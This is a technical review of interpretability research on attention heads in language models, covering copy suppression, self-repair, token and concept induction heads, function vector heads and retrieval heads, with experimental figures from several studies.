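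Wu and colleagues also found that no single head in layer 8 carries the position signal. They exchanged information between sentences along trained directions. This gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time when the direction was in the residual stream, less than 20% of the time when they used heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, and never when they used a single head. Yet Merullo and colleagues could redirect head 9.9's attention with 8.10 alone. The results are compatible if the values Merullo and colleagues set by hand were larger than those 8.10 normally writes. The two groups also measured different outcomes, since Wu and colleagues looked at the final answer and Merullo and colleagues looked at attention.

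This difference matters most for the Laundry List. Makelov and colleagues call a set of directions dormant if setting them to values from ordinary runs has almost no effect, but setting them to some other values has a large one. For names, Merullo and colleagues swapped ordinary values between sentences and deleted parts of the weights, and both changes affected the model as expected. For the Laundry List, they report only tests with values set by hand, so the three-dimensional space could be dormant in that task.

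Running the same experiments on lists would test this. Researchers could check whether the model's own signals lie in the right region of the space more often when it answers correctly. They could also check whether deleting the three parts lowers accuracy more than deleting three random ones. The most direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in which object is missing. If swapping the parts' ordinary values between the two prompts moved head 9.9's attention to the other missing object, the model would be using the same signal for lists as for names.

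## Copy suppression: one head behind several negative effects

Researchers chose the tasks involving names, acronyms, colours and shopping lists in advance, and a head's role in these few tasks may be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) instead picked one head, 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, and tried to describe what it does across OpenWebText, an open replica of the web text used to train GPT-2.

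Researchers had already described heads of this kind under two names. Wang and colleagues called 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had described anti-induction heads, which do the reverse of an induction head. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues scored the heads of several models on both behaviours. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and 10.7 ranked above every other head in GPT-2 Small on each. McDougall and colleagues concluded that both kinds of head perform the same operation, which they call copy suppression.

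### Three steps

When GPT-2 Small is given "All's fair in love and", components before layer 10 predict that "love" comes next because it has already appeared. At "and", head 10.7 forms a query that reflects this prediction, so it attends back to "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the top prediction. Without head 10.7, the model continues with "love".

In the name task, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head looks harmful there because the prediction is right. In a repeated sequence, the induction heads' prediction is also right. But in ordinary text, a predicted repeat is often wrong. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the earlier layers favour a second "Adobe". The head lowers the logit for "Adobe", which makes the actual next word, "passwords", more likely.

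To see how common such cases are, the researchers replaced the head's effect with its average and measured the change in loss, the model's penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The 5% of predictions where the head helped most accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- a token already in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before 10.7;
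- that token was one of the two to which 10.7 attended most;
- it was also among the ten tokens whose logits 10.7 lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions. The first uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

### Evidence from the weights

The same account makes predictions about the head's matrices, which researchers can check for every token in the vocabulary. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues computed

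W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E),

where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and MLP₀ is the first MLP, whose output represents a token in GPT-2 Small better than the raw embedding does. Each column of this table gives the effect on all output logits when the head attends only to one particular token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for that same token should be among the most negative in the column. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, it is one of the ten most negative. With about 50,000 tokens, chance would give 0.02%.

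Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The pattern found in the weights also appears when the model runs on web text. If the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

The test of the QK circuit uses a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model that is predicting that token, and the first MLP's output for each token as the key. This gives a matrix of scores with one row per query token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, where the query and key come from the same token. For example, a prediction of "love" matches an earlier "love" better than any other token.

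GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a duplicate-token head might also pass this test. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the query built from a token that is present instead of one that is predicted. The diagonal entries ranked much worse, which indicates that 10.7 responds to predictions and not just to repetition.

Both calculations assume that the stream holds one clean piece of information at a time. The match is looser on real text. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the keys of important tokens to their idealised form, the head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

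### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weights show what head 10.7 can do, but not how much of its actual effect is copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. The ablation treats each earlier token's contribution to the sum in the head's equation separately.

At each position, one part of the ablation keeps the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, according to the logit lens, and replaces the rest with averages. The other part projects each remaining contribution onto the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and keeps the result only if it lowers that token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", this would leave little except the contribution from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

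The researchers compared the output probabilities before and after using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The score is

effect preserved = 1 − D_CS / D_mean.

D_CS is the average divergence when the head does only copy suppression, and D_mean is the average divergence when its direct effect on the output is replaced by an average. The score was 76.9% across OpenWebText and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. At a score of 76.9%, if replacing the direct effect shifted the predictions by 0.100, limiting the head to copy suppression would shift them by only 0.023.

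The comparison covers only what 10.7 writes directly to the output, but this route carries most of its effect on the loss.

### What the missing 23.1% could be

Restricting only the sources preserves 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserves 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from discarding part of the head's output.

Part of the head's output suppresses words related to the attended token. In 42% of the web-text cases above, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a variant of it. When the head attends to "prisons", for instance, it may suppress "prison" most. The unembedding vectors of such pairs overlap only partly (average cosine similarity 0.52), so projecting onto the attended token's vector probably discards part of this effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest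 that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name for the head's operation.

The figure also depends on the metric. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely, even if the head changes their logits a good deal. Measured by the average change in loss, the reduced head preserves 82% of the effect, but helpful and harmful changes cancel in that average. When the researchers counted the size of each change regardless of direction, only 45% remained. They also found that head 10.7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, so its benefit comes from the cases in which it helps a lot.

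The 76.9% figure is less striking when compared with other heads' scores. The researchers ran the ablation on every head in the last three layers, including a version that also kept positive contributions. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others retained more than half of their effect, so a score of 50% doesn't indicate copy suppression.

A more serious gap is that the ablation filters the sources but keeps the head's real attention weights, so it takes as given how strongly the head attends to each source. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the unembedding vector of each candidate token, they preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending to a capitalised word. The researchers interpret these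 cases as copy suppression that their method missed, not as a different job. Even so, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing name the poor understanding of the head's query as its main limitation.

The evidence that the head reuses one operation across tasks is strong, since it lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to. Control is shared more loosely than in the earlier cases. Different components predict the repeated token in different texts (name movers in one, induction heads in another), and the head seems to respond to the prediction whichever component makes it. But a large part of the signal in the head's query is still unidentified.

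### Self-repair and importance scores

Copy suppression also partly explains a result from the name task. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the logit difference hardly fell because later heads compensated, an effect now called self-repair. A suppressing head can compensate without a dedicated mechanism for doing so. It pushes against "Mary" only when earlier parts of the model have predicted "Mary", so removing the name movers' prediction also removes the suppression.

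McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal. A head's share of the repair is the change in its contribution divided by the sum of the changes over all later heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the repair.

To check that the name movers control these two heads, the researchers replaced only the input the heads receive from the name movers, using sentences with unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended to the right name only 0.08 more than to the repeated name, and head 11.10 attended to both almost exactly equally. The heads' preference for the right name therefore comes mostly from the name movers.

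The backup name movers produce much of the remaining repair through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The unembedding direction explains little of this. Other repair doesn't involve attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some of it to layer normalisation and some to small sets of MLP neurons that stop counteracting a component once it is removed.

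That work gives a simple calculation of how this distorts importance scores. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later one responds by subtracting 1.4, or 70% of it, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the first component also removes the second's response, so the logit falls by only 0.6, and the first component looks less than a third as important as its direct effect of 2 would suggest.

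The suppressing head also gets a misleading ablation score. On a task where the predicted repeat is the right answer, removing the head improves performance, so a search for components that help will leave it out of the circuit even though it responds strongly to the task. Two suppressing heads can also mask each other's effects. When head 10.7 has lowered a prediction, head 11.10 has less to suppress, and when a researcher ablates 10.7, 11.10 does some of that suppression instead. Comparing two circuits built from ablation scores may therefore miss a head that does the same thing in both tasks.

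### Why training would produce such a head

McDougall and colleagues offered three speculative explanations for copy suppression. A suppressing head might keep the model from being overconfident, since a very confident wrong prediction is penalized heavily and extra confidence in a right one gains little. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 does turn GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head might instead correct crude copying by earlier components, which predict too readily that a word already in the text will recur because words often do. Or it could offset a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which tends to make a model predict the current token again. This last explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because the researchers also found a weaker form of it in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

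They proposed examining models partway through training to see whether suppression appears along with copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since reported a similar test, using the name task in Pythia models. For a time early in training, these models tend to choose the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chooses the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general language prediction is improving.

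Some heads already copy the repeated name at this stage. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name those heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted to the new name. The head that later lowers the repeated name does almost nothing yet. They then moved the finished version of that head into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Suppressing head | Its attention to the repeated name, low point → end of training | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | Share of the gap closed |
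|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.702 | 1.876 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.543 | 0.984 | 41% |

One head is enough to reverse the model's average preference in all three cases. The model learns copying before suppression, as the crude-copying explanation predicts. Dahiya and Blondin point out that they haven't shown why this occurs, since the order might come from the training data.

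These heads also differ from 10.7 in that they lower the score of the wrong name, like head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium, and so improve the answer. In the fully trained 160M model, 8.9 gives the repeated name 93% of its attention, even though the model's final output strongly favours the other name. Either the repeated name is still the leading prediction at layer 8, or the head's attention depends on something other than the current prediction.

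### Does the account hold in other models?

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three with the most negative effect on the name task. They also found heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues in larger models, including Llama, but they report none with results as clean as head 10.7's when they projected the heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors.

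A dispute about facts led to an independent test of copy suppression. Ortu and colleagues (2024) had given models prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 Small usually repeats the falsehood, but heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the output towards the true answer. These heads could be suppressing statements that contradict facts the model has learned, or suppressing any copying.

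In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. Multiplying the relevant attention weights by 5 raised the number of true answers in GPT-2 Small from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000, which fits both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, they put the true answer in the first sentence. Accuracy then fell steadily as they strengthened the heads, to below 70% in both models at a multiplier of 10, whereas strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should not have lowered it. Pythia-6.9B mostly wrote "the" or "also" in place of the answer.

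The heads also contribute little to recalling facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 Small prompts, the true answer was already part of the subject's name. With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so when it stopped copying the falsehood, it often copied the answer from the subject's name instead. A multiplier of 10 is far outside normal operation, but modifying random heads from the same layers usually left the model repeating the falsehood. The experiment supports McDougall and colleagues' account of 10.7 and 11.10 as general copy suppression heads, on a task they had not used to develop it.

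The evidence is weaker for the larger model, Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 Small, the main heads push in the same direction whether the answer is a place, a language or an organisation, and only the strength varies. In Pythia-6.9B, head 20.18, which counters the falsehood most strongly, has much less effect when the answer is an organisation. It may still be performing copy suppression, but apparently for a narrower range of words. If most heads are polysemantic, as some researchers estimate, 10.7 would be an exception even within GPT-2 Small.

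Pythia-6.9B also shows a weakness of starting from a whole body of text. Head 24.5 favours the inserted falsehood when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would miss it.

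## Copying tokens and copying meanings: two kinds of induction head

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small suppresses almost any word it attends to, and the main movers of GPT-2 Medium copy colours as well as names. In larger models, researchers have also found two tasks that both look like copying but depend mostly on different heads. The earlier tasks were poorly suited to revealing this because most used single-token words, so copying the token and copying the word had the same result. A tokeniser may split a longer word such as "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", and neither piece has the meaning of the whole. A model could repeat this word by copying the pieces in order, or by copying the meaning and then converting it back into tokens.

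### The original claim about induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to make better predictions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the main mechanism behind it. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, at about the same time as this measure improves. Ablating them in small attention-only models reduced in-context learning by this measure.

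Ablating most other heads improved the measure, even though ablation damages a model. Olsson and colleagues attributed this to a model's ability to predict some tokens either from context or by other means. If an ablation damages the other means, context has more left to contribute, so the measure can improve while the model gets worse. Barez and colleagues attribute the causal evidence to the attention-only models and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

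### Scoring heads for each kind of copying

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguished token induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words. They looked for both in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

The token-copying score uses sequences of random tokens that the model should repeat. A head's output from one such sequence is inserted into a different one, and the score is how much this raises the probability of the next token to be copied. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so only verbatim copying can help the model predict the next one.

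The concept-copying score uses multi-token words and looks one token further ahead. Suppose the model is about to repeat "cardinals". A head that carries only the token "card" can raise the probability of "card" but has no information about what follows. A head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of "inals" at the following position. The score is therefore

concept-copying score = P(second token, with the head's output inserted) − P(second token, without it).

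The researchers ignored the effect on the first token because either kind of head could produce it. A head might also raise the second token's probability by copying a short list of tokens without regard to meaning. To check this, they repeated the measurement on random tokens and found weaker effects.

The scores are very small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, scores 0.0011, roughly ten times the score of the next head, but this means it raises the second token's probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. These scores can be used to rank the heads, but the case for a separate kind of head depends on experiments that change many heads at once.

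The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to repeat "cardinals", a token head attends to "card", the next token to be copied, while a concept head tends to attend to "inals". The model processes text from left to right, so its representation at "card" can't include the rest of the word. Early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the word's meaning at the last token, so a head that copies meanings has to read from there.

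Heads' token-copying and concept-copying scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. This suggests that mostly different heads do the two jobs, though each model had a few heads that ranked high on both.

### What fails when each kind is missing

Feucht and colleagues used vocabulary lists to test what the heads do together. A prompt might list ten French words, such as "chiens", and then their English translations, with the last translation left for the model to supply. In other prompts, the model had to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalised versions, or make an exact copy of English words or of nonsense made from random tokens. The researchers ranked the heads by each score and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked ones with their averages over 1,024 documents.

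In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads destroyed nonsense copying, while performance on tasks that involve meaning fell much more slowly. Ablating the concept heads quickly lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the token-based tasks intact. The separation was largest with about 80 concept heads ablated, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads. Because the two ablations mainly harmed different tasks, this result is stronger than a finding that one ablation hurts one task, which could mean only that the task is fragile.

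Neither ablation had much effect on copying English words. The model can repeat "windowpane" token by token or through its meaning, so either set of heads is enough. A researcher who tested only this task would wrongly conclude that neither set matters. Wang and colleagues' ablations understated the importance of the name movers for the same reason.

The division is less clean in the other models. In Llama-3-8b, capitalisation seems to use both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating the concept heads also damages nonsense copying, and in Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may be partly fused in Pythia-6.9b because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. But OLMo-2-7b was trained on more tokens than Pythia-6.9b, and its two lists of heads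 also overlap more than those of the Llama models, so training length can't fully explain the overlap.

Ablating the concept heads of Llama-2-7b did less damage to the translation of single-token French words than to that of longer ones. Token heads may carry some meaning when one token is the whole word. This limits what the name and colour experiments can show, because a head that copies "Mary" could be copying the token, the meaning or both.

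Ablating 32 token heads also changed how the models repeated ordinary text and code. Llama-2-7b had copied a long sentence exactly, but without these heads it paraphrased the sentence, rearranging phrases and writing "times" instead of "cases". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as different code with the same result, though the other three models' rewrites were not equivalent to the original. Pythia-6.9b's paraphrases were much poorer than those from the other models, as one would expect if its token heads also help to carry meaning.

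### Words without a language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should not depend on the language of the input word. Feucht and colleagues tested this with pairs of translation prompts. In one prompt, the model translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. In the other, it translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they replaced the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in the second prompt with those from the first, Llama-2-7b produced the word for "child" in Chinese, rather than in Spanish or Italian.

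They repeated the experiment with function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Moving these outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Concept heads thus change which word the model writes, and FV heads change its language. But moving FV heads' outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the language to Italian. FV heads worked best on the pair of prompts where concept heads worked worst, so no single pair showed both effects equally clearly. The scoring was also generous, accepting any listed synonym and any output that contained the right word or was part of it.

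A concept head thus writes a meaning that later components can express in several ways. When the head attends to "chiens" in a translation prompt, the logit for "dogs" should rise rather than the logit for "chiens", so the head could fail the copy score used for name movers.

### Function vector heads and learning from examples

In-context learning more commonly means learning a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then give Egypt. The answer, Cairo, appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head cannot copy it. FV heads are a more natural candidate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. The head's FV score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

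Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. They scored induction by how strongly a head attended to the right token in repeated random sequences. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the top heads appeared on both lists.

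These percentages describe very few heads. The smallest model has 48 heads, so each list contains only about one, and finding no overlap there is only weak evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, and an overlap of 5% to 15% amounts to one to three heads. Two random lists of that size would share 0.4 on average. The lists are therefore mostly separate, but where they overlap, they share more heads than chance predicts. The two scores are also related. FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads rank about as high on FV score.

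This relationship affects the ablations. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and tested it on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads. In the first test, removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing FV heads lowered it more than removing induction heads. They then repeated the test, but when ablating induction heads they spared any in the top 2% by FV score, and vice versa.

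With this control, the result depended on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered it substantially. The effect attributed to induction heads in earlier ablations probably came from a few heads that score high as both induction and FV heads.

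The results differ on the older measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this difference more than ablating FV heads did, although the two effects became closer as the models grew. Both claims about in-context learning can therefore be partly right. Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, which induction heads help to predict, but few-shot tasks mostly need something else.

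The induction score measures only part of what Feucht and colleagues call induction. It uses random tokens, so it finds token heads, while a concept head could easily score low. Some concept heads may instead be on the FV list. Feucht and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between concept and FV scores in all four of their models, and in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top FV head by a wide margin. Ablating the FV heads may therefore have removed some copying of meanings as well as the task information.

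### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had been FV heads earlier. A head may therefore serve two tasks at one point in training but not at another.

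One of the two explanations they consider is that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that the model later replaces with a better one. This fits the order of events, but some FV heads never had high induction scores. The other explanation is that the FV heads are polysemantic and combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. This doesn't easily explain why FV heads without significant induction scores matter so much in the ablations.

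The evidence for a change of role relies on attention alone to measure induction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a head's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. It found that scoring an induction head only by where it attends was less effective at identifying the examples that strengthen copying than scoring the whole head, including what it writes. A falling induction score shows that a head has stopped attending in the old way on random tokens, but not how its output has changed.

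Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to learn induction.

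The method suppressed copying but did not eliminate it. Accuracy on repeated random sequences ended 66% lower than in the ordinary model. Only one of the 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention on the right token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. To check whether having fewer tokens to learn from caused the drop, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with suppressed copying.

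| Test at the end of training | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| 34 tasks that require a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Country to capital, with the answer kept out | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The suppressed model did far worse than the ordinary model at picking words out of the prompt, but about as well at producing new answers. Some of the 34 tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score by copying it. When the researchers prevented this, the suppressed model scored higher than the ordinary one. That doesn't necessarily mean it is better at inferring tasks, since the ordinary model may lose points by copying a wrong answer from the examples.

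FV heads and concept heads both developed in the suppressed model, and the FV heads still mattered for the tasks. This counts against the idea that a model must first form strong induction heads. A weaker version of the idea is still possible, because some heads still attended in the induction pattern. The researchers traced part of this remaining attention pattern to the random starting weights. When they gave a newly initialised model the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads, the highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 without any further training.

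The main comparison used one random seed, though supplementary runs with two other seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. It also stopped at step 19,900, shortly after the step where Yin and Steinhardt saw FV heads appear. On translation, the task most closely tied to concept heads, the suppressed model's accuracy was only 6.1% and the ordinary model's was 4.3%. These scores are too low to show much about how well either model copies meanings.

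### One copying operation or several?

All these heads could perform the same general operation, finding a relevant earlier item and copying something from it, and differ only in what they copy. Or they could perform distinct operations that share a name because their attention patterns look alike.

For Llama-2-7b, evidence from both the ablations and the weights favours distinct operations. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads and used the result to transform word vectors. They then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give a vector close to Beijing's. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the model's unprocessed vectors. The token heads' matrices worked better for sums that change spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The test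 is fairly easy, because the correct word only has to be nearer than the other words in the same task. Even so, the two sets of heads evidently extract different information from the same vector.

The case for a general operation is stronger in Pythia-6.9b, where ablating token heads damages both kinds of task, and for single-token words in any model. A general operation is also consistent with the fact that some heads rank high on both scores, and that many heads move from induction to FV during training, though the latter concerns FV heads more than concept heads.

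The label "induction head" may be too broad to settle the matter. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that researchers use the term both for a specific circuit and for any head with a certain behaviour, and that the two definitions do not share a mechanism. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use different strategies in different contexts when the current token has previously been followed by several different tokens. The number of induction heads also depends on the definition. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both attend in the induction pattern and copy what they attend to, whereas a top-2% rule would select about 20.

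Work from 2026 gives the division some support but does not repeat the ablations. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b, using sentences that repeat an item. The heads' attention was strongest when the wording matched, as expected of heads that copy tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a survey of copying heads that is consistent with separate token and concept routes, but the evidence is only a difference in behaviour. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in component for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models show 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. A separate component thus seems able to largely take over verbatim copying.

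Either kind of head can copy common English words, so that task can't distinguish the two readings. Copying nonsense words can, because it blocks the meaning route, and so can translation, because it blocks the token route. Multi-token words make the contrast sharper. A further test would use the same list of French words in two prompts, one asking for a copy and the other for a translation. If a single operation serves both, the same heads should matter in each prompt, and the FV heads should determine the form of the answer. The test would also need rare or invented words, because a model may copy familiar French words through their meaning.

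Words with several meanings make it possible to change the meaning while keeping the tokens fixed. Feucht and colleagues used the weights of the concept heads to read the model's representation of "cardinals", and found words related to birds, Catholicism or sport, depending on the prompt. Researchers could insert a head's output from a passage about birds into one about the Church, then ask the model either to repeat the word or to translate it. Swapping a concept head's output should change the translation but not the repetition, while swapping a token head's output should change neither.

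## Retrieval heads and filter heads in larger models

If a language model with billions of parameters has a common pool of heads for fetching information from its context, the heads that find a company's revenue in an annual report should also help to find its number of employees. Several experiments since 2024 support a common pool within a model, but most of them show only that the same heads matter for several tasks. The best evidence that the heads also perform the same operation in each task comes from list tasks, in which researchers moved a head's query from one prompt to another.

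### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch information using the needle-in-a-haystack test. The test hides a short, unrelated sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Each time the model writes a token of the needle, a head earns credit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token being written. The retrieval score is

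score = needle tokens for which the head earns credit / all tokens in the needle.

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

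Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. A model might recall half of the needle when only some of its retrieval heads were masked, but with more masked it produced a fluent but wrong answer, such as "go to the beach" when the correct answer was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

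Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on other tasks. In Mistral-7B, it lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It also made answers to exam and maths questions worse when the model wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the MLPs, whereas written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

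These results show shared importance. They don't show a shared operation, because the score records only where a head attends.

### Removing one task's heads and testing another

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Mistral-7B model separately on three tasks: answering a question from one paragraph, answering a question by combining facts from three paragraphs, and citing the documents that support a statement. They then compared the heads' retrieval scores between tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tasks give the heads scores in the same proportions and 0 if no head scores above zero on both.

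The retrieval heads for the two question-answering tasks had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral. Their similarity to the heads for the citation task ranged from 0.44 to 0.74. Within the citation task, the heads that attend to the supporting passage were almost entirely different from those that attend to the document's number, with a similarity of 0.08 or less. Zhao and colleagues concluded that there are task-specific subsets of retrieval heads. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the model, so fine-tuning may have contributed to the differences.

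In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used ablation to test whether the same heads matter for different tasks. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US-listed companies submit to the regulator, and ran them on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads by a query-focused score, which measures attention from the question to relevant text. They then ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

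Within each model, ablating one task's heads broadly harmed the other tasks too. The researchers then compared the pattern of damage across models using R², the share of the variation in one model that another model's results account for. Ablating some groups of heads did more damage than ablating others, but the damage from ablating a task's heads in one model only weakly predicted the damage from ablating the same task's heads in another (R² of 0.02 to 0.15, after controlling for the number of heads ablated). Which tasks lost accuracy was more consistent across models (R² of 0.18 to 0.59).

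A task's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the task itself and not only on which heads a model uses for it. This is consistent with the tasks sharing a pool of heads, because losing part of the pool would harm the most demanding tasks first. But general damage to the model would do the same, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. All eight tasks also involve extracting a fact from a filing, so they don't test whether the model could still do other kinds of task.

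A similar overlap exists in models that process images. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studies how Qwen models transcribe text from pictures, a task that resembles copying. In Qwen3-VL, ablating 27 of the 448 heads, chosen for retrieving and copying text, raised the error rate for transcribed text from 0.012 to 0.166 and lowered the score for transcribed formulas from 0.970 to 0.528. The paper interprets this as reuse of a copying operation, although the sets of heads used for the two tasks only partly overlap. The ablation shows that some heads matter for both tasks, but the interpretation that they copy in both relies on the tasks being similar.

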